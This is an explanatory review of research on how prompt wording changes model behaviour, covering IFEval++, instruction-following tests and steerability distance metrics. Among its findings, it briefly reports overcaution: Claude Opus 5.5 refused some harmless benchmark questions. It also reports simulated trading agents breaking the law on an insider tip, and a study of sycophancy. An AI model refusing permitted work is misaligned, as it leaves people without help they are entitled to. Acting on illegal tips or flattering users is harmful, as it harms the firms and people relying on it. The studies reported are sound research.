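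For stronger models, the result depends on how the tester chooses the paraphrases. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 questions about bird flu from online discussions, with five reformulations of each and 30 runs of every prompt. Both models' answers were consistent in meaning. For 13 of the questions, GPT-5's answers agreed even more closely across reformulations than across repeated runs of the same prompt. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a model built to generate paraphrases that expose factual errors. It counted only paraphrases that kept the meaning, and only questions that the tested model had first answered correctly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase, but all of them, including GPT-5, failed on some questions when given several paraphrases. Ordinary users aren't searching for a phrasing that fails, so they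 probably see something closer to the first result.

### When the wording changes what a model does

Strict matching cannot explain a change in a model's actions. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of the Aithos Foundation tested seven models in a simulation where each one works as a trading agent for a company facing bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a coming merger, and trading on it would be illegal. The researchers worded the scenario in 36 ways and ran each version 300 times. For Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the lowest and highest rates of illegal trading across the wordings differed by 70 to 88 percentage points.

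The company's name alone had a large effect on Llama. According to the longer account, Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the model broke the law in 43% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners" and in 88% when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management". Each name had 300 runs, so chance would typically move these figures by only two or three points. Some of the other versions changed more than the wording. In one, the loss on the stock went from 7% to 8%, the merger became an acquisition, and the tip gave the day of the announcement. Such details could affect how profitable a trade looked, but a company's name gives no reason to break the law.

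These swings are far larger than the few-point gaps on benchmarks, partly because they come from a single scenario. A benchmark averages over many questions, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. A fairer comparison is with a single benchmark question, which a model may get right under one template and wrong under another.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip no matter how the researchers phrased it. Aithos cautions that this alone doesn't show they are robust in general. A near-zero rate of trading on the tip can hide a slight shift in a model's inclination to do so.

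A small study in July 2026 tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, which GPT-4o-mini rewrote in 26 ways, from adding typos to changing the tone. Most of these changes had no consistent effect across models and tests. The exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. This edit may also change the meaning of the request, since someone who asks hypothetically may want a different kind of answer.

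Small effects were hard to detect in this study because each model answered each rewritten prompt only four times. Where answers were scored yes or no, one different answer changed the result for that prompt by 25 points. On the sycophancy test, however, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did, so the models may have reacted to the wording, each differently.

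Other choices are much less sensitive to phrasing. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would deal with first in minor accidents, such as an e-book reader falling into shallow water where a healthy dog is standing. Models often chose the dog, and some wrote in their reasoning that living beings come before property. When the researchers removed that rule from the reasoning of three Qwen models, the models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Paraphrasing the rule had no such effect. Four models also showed no reliable shift in their choices across 262 paraphrased prompts.

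### Open-ended requests to models of late 2026

Creative requests have no correct answer to keep the output steady. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) gave ten models the prompt "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Three model judges then checked ten features of each creature, such as how it moves and senses, and counted how many differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. The table gives average scores out of ten for the original prompt and two of its five rewordings. The first rewording asks the model to picture an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth", and the second asks what the creature looks like and how it lives.

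| Model | Original | "Organism" | "Looks like and how it lives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 6.57 | 3.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 5.40 | 4.10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 7.80 | 5.17 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 | 7.40 | 7.97 |

The "organism" prompt raised the scores of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average. Such a uniform shift suggests that the models were responding to meaning. "Organism" covers plants and microbes, while "creature" suggests an animal, so a stranger description is a reasonable response. The score changes from the other rewording are harder to justify this way, because five models' scores rose and five fell. Some of that may be noise, since each model answered each rewording only ten times.

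*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four. The models could solve nearly all of them at least once, but not consistently across repeated runs and small surface variations. Most of the inconsistency was in basic visual perception. The combined result doesn't separate the effect of the variations from ordinary differences between runs.

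### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu trace wording sensitivity to the way a model represents equivalent prompts. Each layer of the network turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Write h₀ and h₁ for the hidden states of two equivalent prompts, Δh for the difference between them, and π(y | h) for the probability that the model gives to the correct next token y. When the difference is small, approximately:

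|Δ log π(y | h)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

The left side is how much the log-probability of the correct token changes between the prompts. The first factor on the right is how steeply that log-probability changes with the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. If the network brought equivalent prompts together, that distance would approach zero and the two probabilities would have to be nearly equal. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier brings pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. In one of the models, typos pushed the hidden states furthest apart, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms.

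A large distance between two prompts' hidden states allows the answers to differ but doesn't force them to. To test whether the distance causes sensitivity, Liu and Chu made the two hidden states identical at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. But this change also removes most of the information that later layers could use to tell the prompts apart, which weakens the evidence. The comparison with the image classifier is also imperfect. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of one, which limits the distance between them to 2, so the language model's distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth in distance may only reflect longer vectors in later layers. None of the language models had more than 4 billion parameters.

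In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for what a model's responses to different prompts have in common. They translated into words the output of each attention head, a part of the network that carries information from one token to another. For some heads, these words identified the task. If the model had to give the antonym of "push", for instance, the top words included "opposite". In Llama 3.1 8B, on average 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it.

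Prompts that led to wrong answers activated these heads more weakly. Yang, Li and colleagues took the heads' average output on successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it while the model processed prompts that had failed. This corrected some of the answers, which is good evidence that a weak signal had caused those failures. Other failures involved a competing task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked for the match to the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*. The expected answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, so the prompt was ambiguous and the model's answer made some sense.

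This account is compatible with Liu and Chu's, since the same heads could respond more strongly to one phrasing than another, pushing the hidden states apart. But it covers only part of the problem. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and most of the tasks could be named in a word or two, such as finding a capital city. Instructions like "be tactful but honest" may work differently.

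### Reducing wording sensitivity

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The most successful was batch calibration, which corrects a model's tendency to favor certain answers under a given format. It averages the model's log-probabilities for each answer over many inputs and subtracts those averages before choosing an answer. This raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between formats on six. But it relies on the possible answers being about equally common. When the researchers made one answer correct 90% of the time, batch calibration lost more accuracy than the alternatives.

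Calibration also requires the model's probabilities. If a company withholds them, a user can instead ask the same question in several formats and take the most common answer. This reduced the average gap from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, but it requires running the model several times. More specific prompts may also help. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* found that, across 132,000 prompt variants, higher average performance went with lower variance, and it attributes the greater stability to technical terms and explicit directions. Part of that relationship may arise simply because scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

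Training has helped less than one might expect. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on examples in varied formats. This made the models more accurate but narrowed the gap between formats for only one of them. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four small models on 48 datasets and tested them on other kinds of tasks. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst prompt remained at 40–57% of performance. They scored answers mainly by word overlap, so strict scoring may account for some of that gap.

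One obstacle is that different phrasings can produce conflicting adjustments during training. For 57–64% of parameters, at least one phrasing would have increased the value while another would have decreased it, so the adjustments partly cancelled out. Using only one phrasing in each training step avoids this, and it raised the smallest Llama model's score on its worst prompts from 0.21 to 0.36. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh's master's thesis, addresses the conflict more directly. One of its methods finds the direction in which most phrasings would move each parameter and discards the adjustments that oppose it. On models in which training could adjust every parameter, this nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

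A remedy could also go too far and teach a model to treat "eats pork" and "eats no pork" as the same request. Of the methods Sadrieh and Štefánik tested, only CoIN is designed to prevent this directly. It trains the model to produce similar hidden states for equivalent prompts and different ones for prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. CoIN separated equivalent pairs from lookalike pairs well when the text included the correct answer, with a difference of 0.74–0.79 in its similarity measure. When the text was only the prompt, which is all a model has when a user asks something, CoIN's advantage over other methods was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best simpler method.

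## Do models notice when a small detail changes what is asked?

To find out whether a model notices the change from "eats pork" to "eats no pork", researchers need tests in which a few different words change what a correct response must be, rather than paraphrases, which keep the meaning the same. One such test uses requirements that a short program can check, such as a word limit.

### Checking instructions with code

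IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, has 541 prompts that each combine a task with one or more requirements, mostly about the form of the answer. For example, a model must write a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well, and a program counts the words. There are 25 types of requirement, including avoiding commas, writing only in lowercase, giving exactly four bullet points and ending with a particular phrase. Under strict scoring, a response passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. Strict scoring of format is easier to defend here than on a science quiz, because the user asked for the format.

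The best models have little room left to improve on IFEval. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports IFEval scores for 66 models, ranging from 56.7% to 95.1%, the narrowest range of its four benchmarks. Grok 3 Mini came first, although Gemini 3 Pro had the top score on two harder knowledge tests.

A high score on one version of each request doesn't show that a model can handle slightly different versions. In a pilot experiment for *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 48 IFEval prompts with word limits into templates. They filled in "at least", "at most" or "around" and every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, which produced 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell sharply as the number changed. Moving the limit from "at most 600" to "at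 most 610" made many cases fail, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second.

### Ten versions of each request

For the main experiment, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++. A language model wrote nine "cousin prompts" for each of the 541 originals, three of each kind:

- A rephrased prompt words the request differently but keeps the task and the requirements.
- A prompt with a distractor adds a compatible requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs.
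- A reconfigured prompt changes the requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Some requirements have no setting to change, such as replying in JSON (a standard data format). In those cases, the prompt keeps the requirement and changes the task.

Automatic rewriting can produce impossible requests, or requests that the scoring program would mark wrongly. To filter these out, GPT-5-mini checked each new prompt against the scoring program's code. In a trial on 3,000 prompts with planted errors, it caught all but three. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. IFEval itself contained some, including a prompt to repeat a passage containing commas while avoiding commas. Dong and colleagues corrected these before running their tests.

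Their measure, reliable@k, scores a case 1 if the responses to all k versions pass and 0 if any fails. The benchmark score is the average over all cases. With k = 1, reliable@k is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows results for four of them, as percentages. The three middle columns give reliable@4, which covers the original prompt and three cousin prompts of one kind.

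| Model | Original only | With rephrased versions | With added requirements | With changed requirements or tasks | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model, and Llama 3.3 70B was the most reliable open one. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% relative to its original score, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell the most, by 61.8%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th among open models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten versions.

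Rephrasing did less harm than adding or changing a requirement. This doesn't necessarily mean that models overlooked the changes, because some of the new requests are harder. A model can satisfy "at least 400 words" by writing at length, but it has to control the length for "around 450 words".

Results varied widely with the type of requirement. Averaged over six leading models, accuracy was 99.1% and reliable@10 was 96.0% on requests for a title in double angle brackets, compared with 79.7% and 38.7% on requests to write entirely in capital letters. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have not learned well which tokens contain lowercase letters.

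### How much of the drop comes from stricter counting

Almost any score short of 100% drops when a model must pass ten versions of a request instead of one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, and passing one did not make it more likely to pass another, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, of cases. If all its failures fell in the same 4.1% of cases, it would pass all ten in 95.9%. The actual figure is 78.4%, so the failures cluster in certain cases, but far from completely. In 17.5% of cases, GPT-5 met the original request but failed at least one of the other nine versions.

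The 66% figure is based on the assumption that the cousins are as easy as the originals. If they are harder, the figure for independent failures would be even lower, and the clustering would be stronger.

The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, passes 58% of individual versions. By the same calculation, its reliable@10 would be about 0.4% if its failures were independent. It scored 22.2%, so its failures also cluster heavily. But a model that starts at 58% drops far more under reliable@10 than one that starts at 95.9%. Relative drops are therefore a poor way to compare how well different models handle small changes.

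Models also fail when the same prompt is repeated unchanged. Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times on four models at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs in 85.6% of cases, but passed all ten different versions in only 71.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 58.8%. In the tests with different versions, the models always chose the most probable token, so sampling variation can't explain the lower scores, and changing the request evidently causes additional failures.

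Some of the remaining failures may be due to flawed prompts in the benchmark. A model fails a whole case if it fails any one version, so if 1% of the new prompts were impossible to satisfy, even a perfect model could fail nearly 9% of cases. Dong and colleagues cite GPT-5's score of 78.4% as evidence that most cases are valid. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many of the other 21.6% are valid.

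### What a pass leaves open

Passing doesn't show that the output followed the change closely. If a user raises the minimum from 400 words to 450, a model that writes the same 600-word post both times passes both versions. With distractors, the program checks only the original requirements, so a model that ignored the added one would still pass. The program also doesn't check whether the response does the task, a gap Dong and colleagues acknowledge. A 450-word post about tennis would meet the word minimum for a post about sleep.

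IFEval++ measures whether a model keeps meeting requirements when a request varies. It can expose a model that fails to adapt, but a high score could come partly from responses that suit many versions of the request at once.

### Attempts to improve reliability

If developers could predict which versions of a prompt a model will fail to follow, they could choose a better one in advance. Dong and colleagues tested three predictors on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a prompt the model followed above one it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' own statements of confidence scored 0.55 and 0.52. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the prompt's text is to the model, did no better. A simple classifier using the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt scored 0.76 on both models. The hidden state therefore contains some information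 about whether the model will fail before it writes anything, but not enough to predict failure reliably.

Training helped when the examples were close to the test. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on extra cousin prompts raised its reliable@10 from about 35% to over 45%, while training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered it. The extra prompts came from the same IFEval originals as the test prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain may reflect practice on these particular tasks more than a general ability to handle small changes.

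Letting a model reason longer before answering usually improved reliability, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Newer models show a similar benefit. *Humanity's First Exam* includes 13 families of questions with strict formatting rules or prohibitions. Across 18 models, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of these families answered without error by an average of 28.5 percentage points.

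The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and keep one that passed an automatic check. With only three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B's single-response score, and the gains levelled off at around 12 responses. This works because a program can check whether a response has the right number of words. There is no equally reliable program for checking whether an email is tactful, and the method doesn't make any single response more sensitive to the instruction. Telling the model in the system prompt to follow instructions carefully did not help.

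### Instructions that depart from a familiar task

A more direct way to test whether a model registers a changed detail is to make its usual answer wrong. Lim and Lim (2025) did this in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* by labelling multiple-choice options A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and telling the model to reply with only the letter, number or Roman numeral. The correct option stays the same, but the symbol the model should give changes with the labels.

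On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 20 open models averaged 63% when the answer options were labelled with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 64% with numbers but 0% with letters, where random guessing would give 25%. Adding solved examples in the right format didn't significantly improve scores. Being large wasn't enough to prevent the gap either, since one 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 81% with numbers and 8% with Roman numerals on a small sample of the questions. But the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo 2 models varied by only about one point across the three formats.

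Lim and Lim accepted only exact matches, so a model that wrote the right letter followed by the option's text got no credit. That answer breaks the instruction to give only the letter, but it is a milder fault than using the wrong kind of label, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. They also compressed the models to fit them on one graphics card, which may have lowered some scores.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, changed the task itself. They asked five Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate counts only questions that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction:

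Failure rate = P(normal answer under the unusual instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

This condition excludes questions that the model couldn't answer. Without it, a model that couldn't answer any of them would appear to follow the unusual instruction, because it would often give a wrong answer by accident.

When told to choose an incorrect option on a reading-comprehension test, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still chose the correct one about 96% of the time, while the largest (27 billion) did so about 4% of the time. On school science questions, the rate was 80% for the smallest model and 0.5% for the largest. A model that picked at random would choose the correct option about a quarter of the time, so the largest model must have used both the instruction and its knowledge of the right answer.

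The arithmetic results are weaker evidence, because any number other than the original answer counts as a departure, even if it isn't double. They were also less regular. On one set of problems, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% under the normal instruction, but when told to double the answer, it gave the undoubled one more often than the 9-billion-parameter model. None of the tasks let the models write out an explanation first, which might have helped.

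Farajidizaji and Raina worded each instruction in three ways. The wording mattered most for the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which followed the unusual instruction under some phrasings but not others. The smallest models mostly ignored it however it was phrased, and the largest mostly followed it. A model that is beginning to respond to what the user wants may therefore look more sensitive to wording than a smaller model that doesn't respond at all.

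### Small changes and the models of late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* tests newer models than IFEval++ does, with a similar design. It has 136 families of four questions, and the small changes between questions in a family can alter the answer. In one family, each question comes with a picture of multicolored text and asks for the colors of different letters: the second letter of every word, the third letter, every vowel, or the second consonant. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try. In 92.4% of families, it would be right on all four questions in four tries at each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on both measures, at 91.2% and 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

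Failures in these families clustered much less than GPT-5's did on IFEval++. For the 12 best models, the share of families without an error was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than it would be if failures on the four questions were independent. When a model made an error in a family, it usually failed on only one question, and different models tended to fail on the same one. The difference from IFEval++ may arise because the versions of an IFEval++ case often share a requirement that is hard for the model, such as writing in capitals. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the difficulty more often seems to lie in one question or picture.

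Besides the failures of vision, some errors came from overlooking a change. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle even though the question had changed a key condition. The figure is approximate because a model judge assigned these causes. Such errors made up less than 1% of all answers, on questions that the researchers had selected because earlier models failed them.

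### Where a changed word takes effect

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, looked inside three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asks for the value of "glyph" and the other for that of "fruit". In other pairs, one prompt asks for the first letter of "moonlight" and the other for the last, or one asks which of two people wanted to go to the park and the other asks who wanted to go to the river.

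Their method, activation patching, replaces part of one computation with part of another. While the model processes the "glyph" prompt, the researchers replace the hidden state of "glyph" at one layer with the hidden state of "fruit" from the partner prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the answer changes from "sigma" to "orange", the later layers were still using the hidden state at that word. Repeating the swap at every layer shows where they stop using it.

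In the early layers, the swap usually changed the answer. Beyond a certain layer, which varied with the model and the task, it almost never did. In the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the hidden state at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect until shortly after that layer, when it began to change the answer. Information about the changed word had apparently moved to the position from which the model produces its answer. The boundary was at a similar depth when the task had two steps, such as looking up a value and then giving its first letter.

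The swaps show only that later layers no longer depend on the hidden state at the changed word. Pola and Balasubramanian go further and interpret the boundary as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts to carry it out. Their control experiment adds little because it swapped hidden states at words before the instruction. These models process text from left to right, so those states are the same in both prompts and swapping them can't change anything.

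The experiment also used simple tasks with one-word answers and tracked how a changed word changes the answer. When a model overlooks the word, the information might never leave the word's position in the prompt, or a later layer might lose it or override it with a more familiar answer. Applying the same swaps to prompts that a model gets wrong could help distinguish these possibilities.

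## Does the output change by the amount requested, and in nothing else?

A pass-or-fail check, such as whether a post has at least 400 words, can't show whether a model changed a text too much or too little, or altered something else. Measuring these errors requires a scale for each quality the user might want to change. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Trenton Chang and colleagues construct such scales and measure steerability by the distance between the text a user wanted and the text the model wrote.

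### Steerability as a distance

Chang and colleagues score every text from 0 to 1 on four qualities. Reading difficulty is calculated with a school-grade formula and rises with longer sentences and longer words. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Lexical diversity reflects how far a text runs before it starts to repeat words, and length is the number of words. Together, the four scores give each text a position in a four-dimensional space, and each request is for the model to move the text from one position to another.

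Write z₀ for the source text, z\* for the goal and ẑ for the output, and let u be an arrow of length one that points from the source toward the goal. The measures are:

- Steering error: ‖z\* − ẑ‖, the straight-line distance between the output and the goal.
- Miscalibration: |(z\* − ẑ) · u| / ‖z\* − z₀‖, the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
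- Orthogonality: ‖(z\* − ẑ) − ((z\* − ẑ) · u) u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖, the part of the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. Scored as (reading difficulty, formality), the source is at (0.4, 0.4), the goal is at (0.7, 0.4) and the model's rewrite is at (0.6, 0.6). The rewrite misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. The user asked for a change of 0.3 in difficulty and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The text moved about 0.28 in total and 0.2 at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

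Orthogonality is 0 if the text moves exactly along the requested line and 1 if it moves entirely at right angles to it. Chang and colleagues interpret it as the proportion of movement that the user didn't ask for. Strictly, it is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so moving equally along the line and at right angles to it gives 0.71 instead of 0.5.

### Results on rewriting

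The main test uses 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television synopses, with 32 goals for each. Every goal changes three of the four qualities by between 0.1 and 0.7 and keeps the fourth fixed. The researchers spread the goals evenly, so an unusual request for a more formal but shorter text counts as much as a common one for a more formal and longer text. A template turns each goal into words, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no adverb otherwise. The researchers score changes by the same ranges, so a model isn't penalized for missing an exact figure that the prompt didn't mention.

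The median steering error of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models came closer to the requested amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, improved much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median, 0.718, even with an instruction in the prompt to change nothing else. A movement in a random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.91.

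Chang and colleagues conclude that side effects are severe, but the 0.718 combines side effects with uneven progress on the requested changes, because every request in the main test involves three changes. Suppose a user asks for a text to be made 0.4 harder to read and 0.4 more formal, and the model makes it 0.4 harder to read but no more formal. The model has changed nothing that the user wanted to keep, yet its orthogonality is 0.71, because the text moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction.

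Requests for a single change give clearer evidence. When the prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read and didn't mention formality, the texts tended to become more formal as well. The same link made it harder for the model to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (median error 0.535) than in the same direction (0.404). GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study had similar trouble.

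Difficult prose is often formal, so the model may be reproducing a pattern in the language. But the two formulas allow a writer to separate difficulty from formality, for example by using formal vocabulary in short sentences. In an analysis they call preliminary, Chang and colleagues also compared the correlations between qualities in the source texts with those in the part of Llama 3.1 8B's changes that neither the source nor the request explained. Many had the opposite sign, which suggests that the model adds correlations of its own. No human editors attempted the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the error a skilled writer would avoid.

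### Attempts to reduce the error

Changing the prompt mostly affected how much the output changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt included specific advice, such as to use fewer contractions, and left out the instruction to change nothing else. That instruction slightly reduced side effects, but orthogonality, which measures them, stayed high under every prompt.

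Best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N rewrites comes nearest the goal, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model achieved with one. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did. Beyond four attempts, doubling the number never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. The method also requires the goal's coordinates, which a real user wouldn't supply.

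Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce its steering error, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They kept only two axes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked for one change at a time. The table gives average results on 64 texts not used in training.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
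| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training led the model to make much more of the requested change, but it didn't reduce side effects. The low orthogonality before training is partly misleading, because the model often changed very little, and an unchanged text has no side effects. It returned 13% of the texts word for word.

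Training also brought the model's orthogonality scores for requests to change difficulty and formality in opposite directions closer to its scores for requests to change them in the same direction. The gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of more independent control. But it shrank mostly because the same-direction scores worsened, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the opposite-direction scores improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

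When asked to make a celebrity news story much more informal, the trained model filled it with phrases like "all like super angry". The adverbs and interjections lowered the formality score as intended, but they also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. As a side effect, the measured reading difficulty rose by almost three school grades, although few readers would find the new version harder.

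### What a model can produce and what a user can get

The distance measure assumes that each goal is reachable. Chang and colleagues keep every score between 0 and 1, since a very informal message can't become much more informal, but a model may still be unable to reach every combination of scores without changing the content. The length scale runs from 78 to 1,509 words, so the largest requests call for about 1,000 extra words. A model can't add that many to a short Reddit post about an embarrassing evening without inventing details.

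Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, avoid this problem by setting goals that the model has already produced. They divide a user's loss into two gaps:

r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

Here r measures how well an output serves the user's goal, and h is the output the user ends up with. The highest r among all possible outputs is r\*(X), and the highest among those the model can produce is r\*(S). The producibility gap, r\*(X) − r\*(S), is what the user loses because the model can't write anything better. The steerability gap, r\*(S) − r(h), is what the user loses by not getting the best output the model can write. A model that could write only one dinner menu would have no steerability gap, since everyone would get its best menu, but most people would still be badly served.

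To measure the steerability gap alone, the researchers had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style. They showed people both versions and gave them five attempts to make the same model reproduce the new one. Participants couldn't use words from the target headline unless the original also contained them. The study covered 118 headlines and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other people rated the results and were very satisfied with only 17% of them. They preferred the last attempt to the first only about half the time, so revising the prompt didn't reliably improve the result.

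The 17% probably understates how often people get what they want in everyday use. Reproducing a specific headline without its words is harder than getting one that is good enough, and "very satisfied" was the highest of four ratings. Even the prompt that produced the target might give a different headline on another run.

A larger study tested ten image generators with 554 target images. In 54% of cases, raters thought the user's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it, which means the model had failed to follow a reasonable description. Revising the prompt helped somewhat. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, but extra attempts explain much of the gain. When a language model reworded the user's first prompt without seeing the target, it achieved 52% of the improvement that people did, measured by the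 best image in the same number of attempts.

Vafa and colleagues let users of an older image generator pick from variations of the current image, and trained the system to suggest useful ones. The final image was closer to the target than the first image was in 74% of cases, compared with 55% when users rewrote their prompts. This suggests that some of the steerability gap comes from having to describe changes in words.

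*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can reach a requested output level at all. It calls a level reachable from an opening prompt if some sequence of user messages leads the model to it. A model is controllable over a range of levels if it can reach all of them from every opening prompt. Both properties are separate from calibration, which requires the output to track the level requested.

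Nobody can try every possible message, so Cheng and colleagues calculate how many random attempts are enough. They divide the scale into N bins and require at least

m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

attempts, and never fewer than N. With probability 1 − δ, these will reveal every bin that turns up in at least a proportion p of attempts. For 20 bins, with δ and p both 0.05, that means 117 attempts. A bin that never appears is one that such messages rarely reach, though a cleverer message might still get there.

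Cheng and colleagues used this method on language models and image generators and found that the models were seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks. The results varied widely with the model and the task. The assumption that every goal is reachable is therefore doubtful, and some of the error on the rewriting test may come from goals the models could not reach.

### How much is "slightly"?

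Vague requests may account for more of the error. On Chang and colleagues' length scale, a change of 0.2 is about 290 words. If a user asks for a 150-word text to be "longer", with no adverb, the model must nearly triple it to land in the right range. Doubling the text counts as only "slightly longer" and is scored as an undershoot, though few users would agree. Chang and colleagues accept that some miscalibration is inevitable because a model has no information about how the test defines "slightly" and "much".

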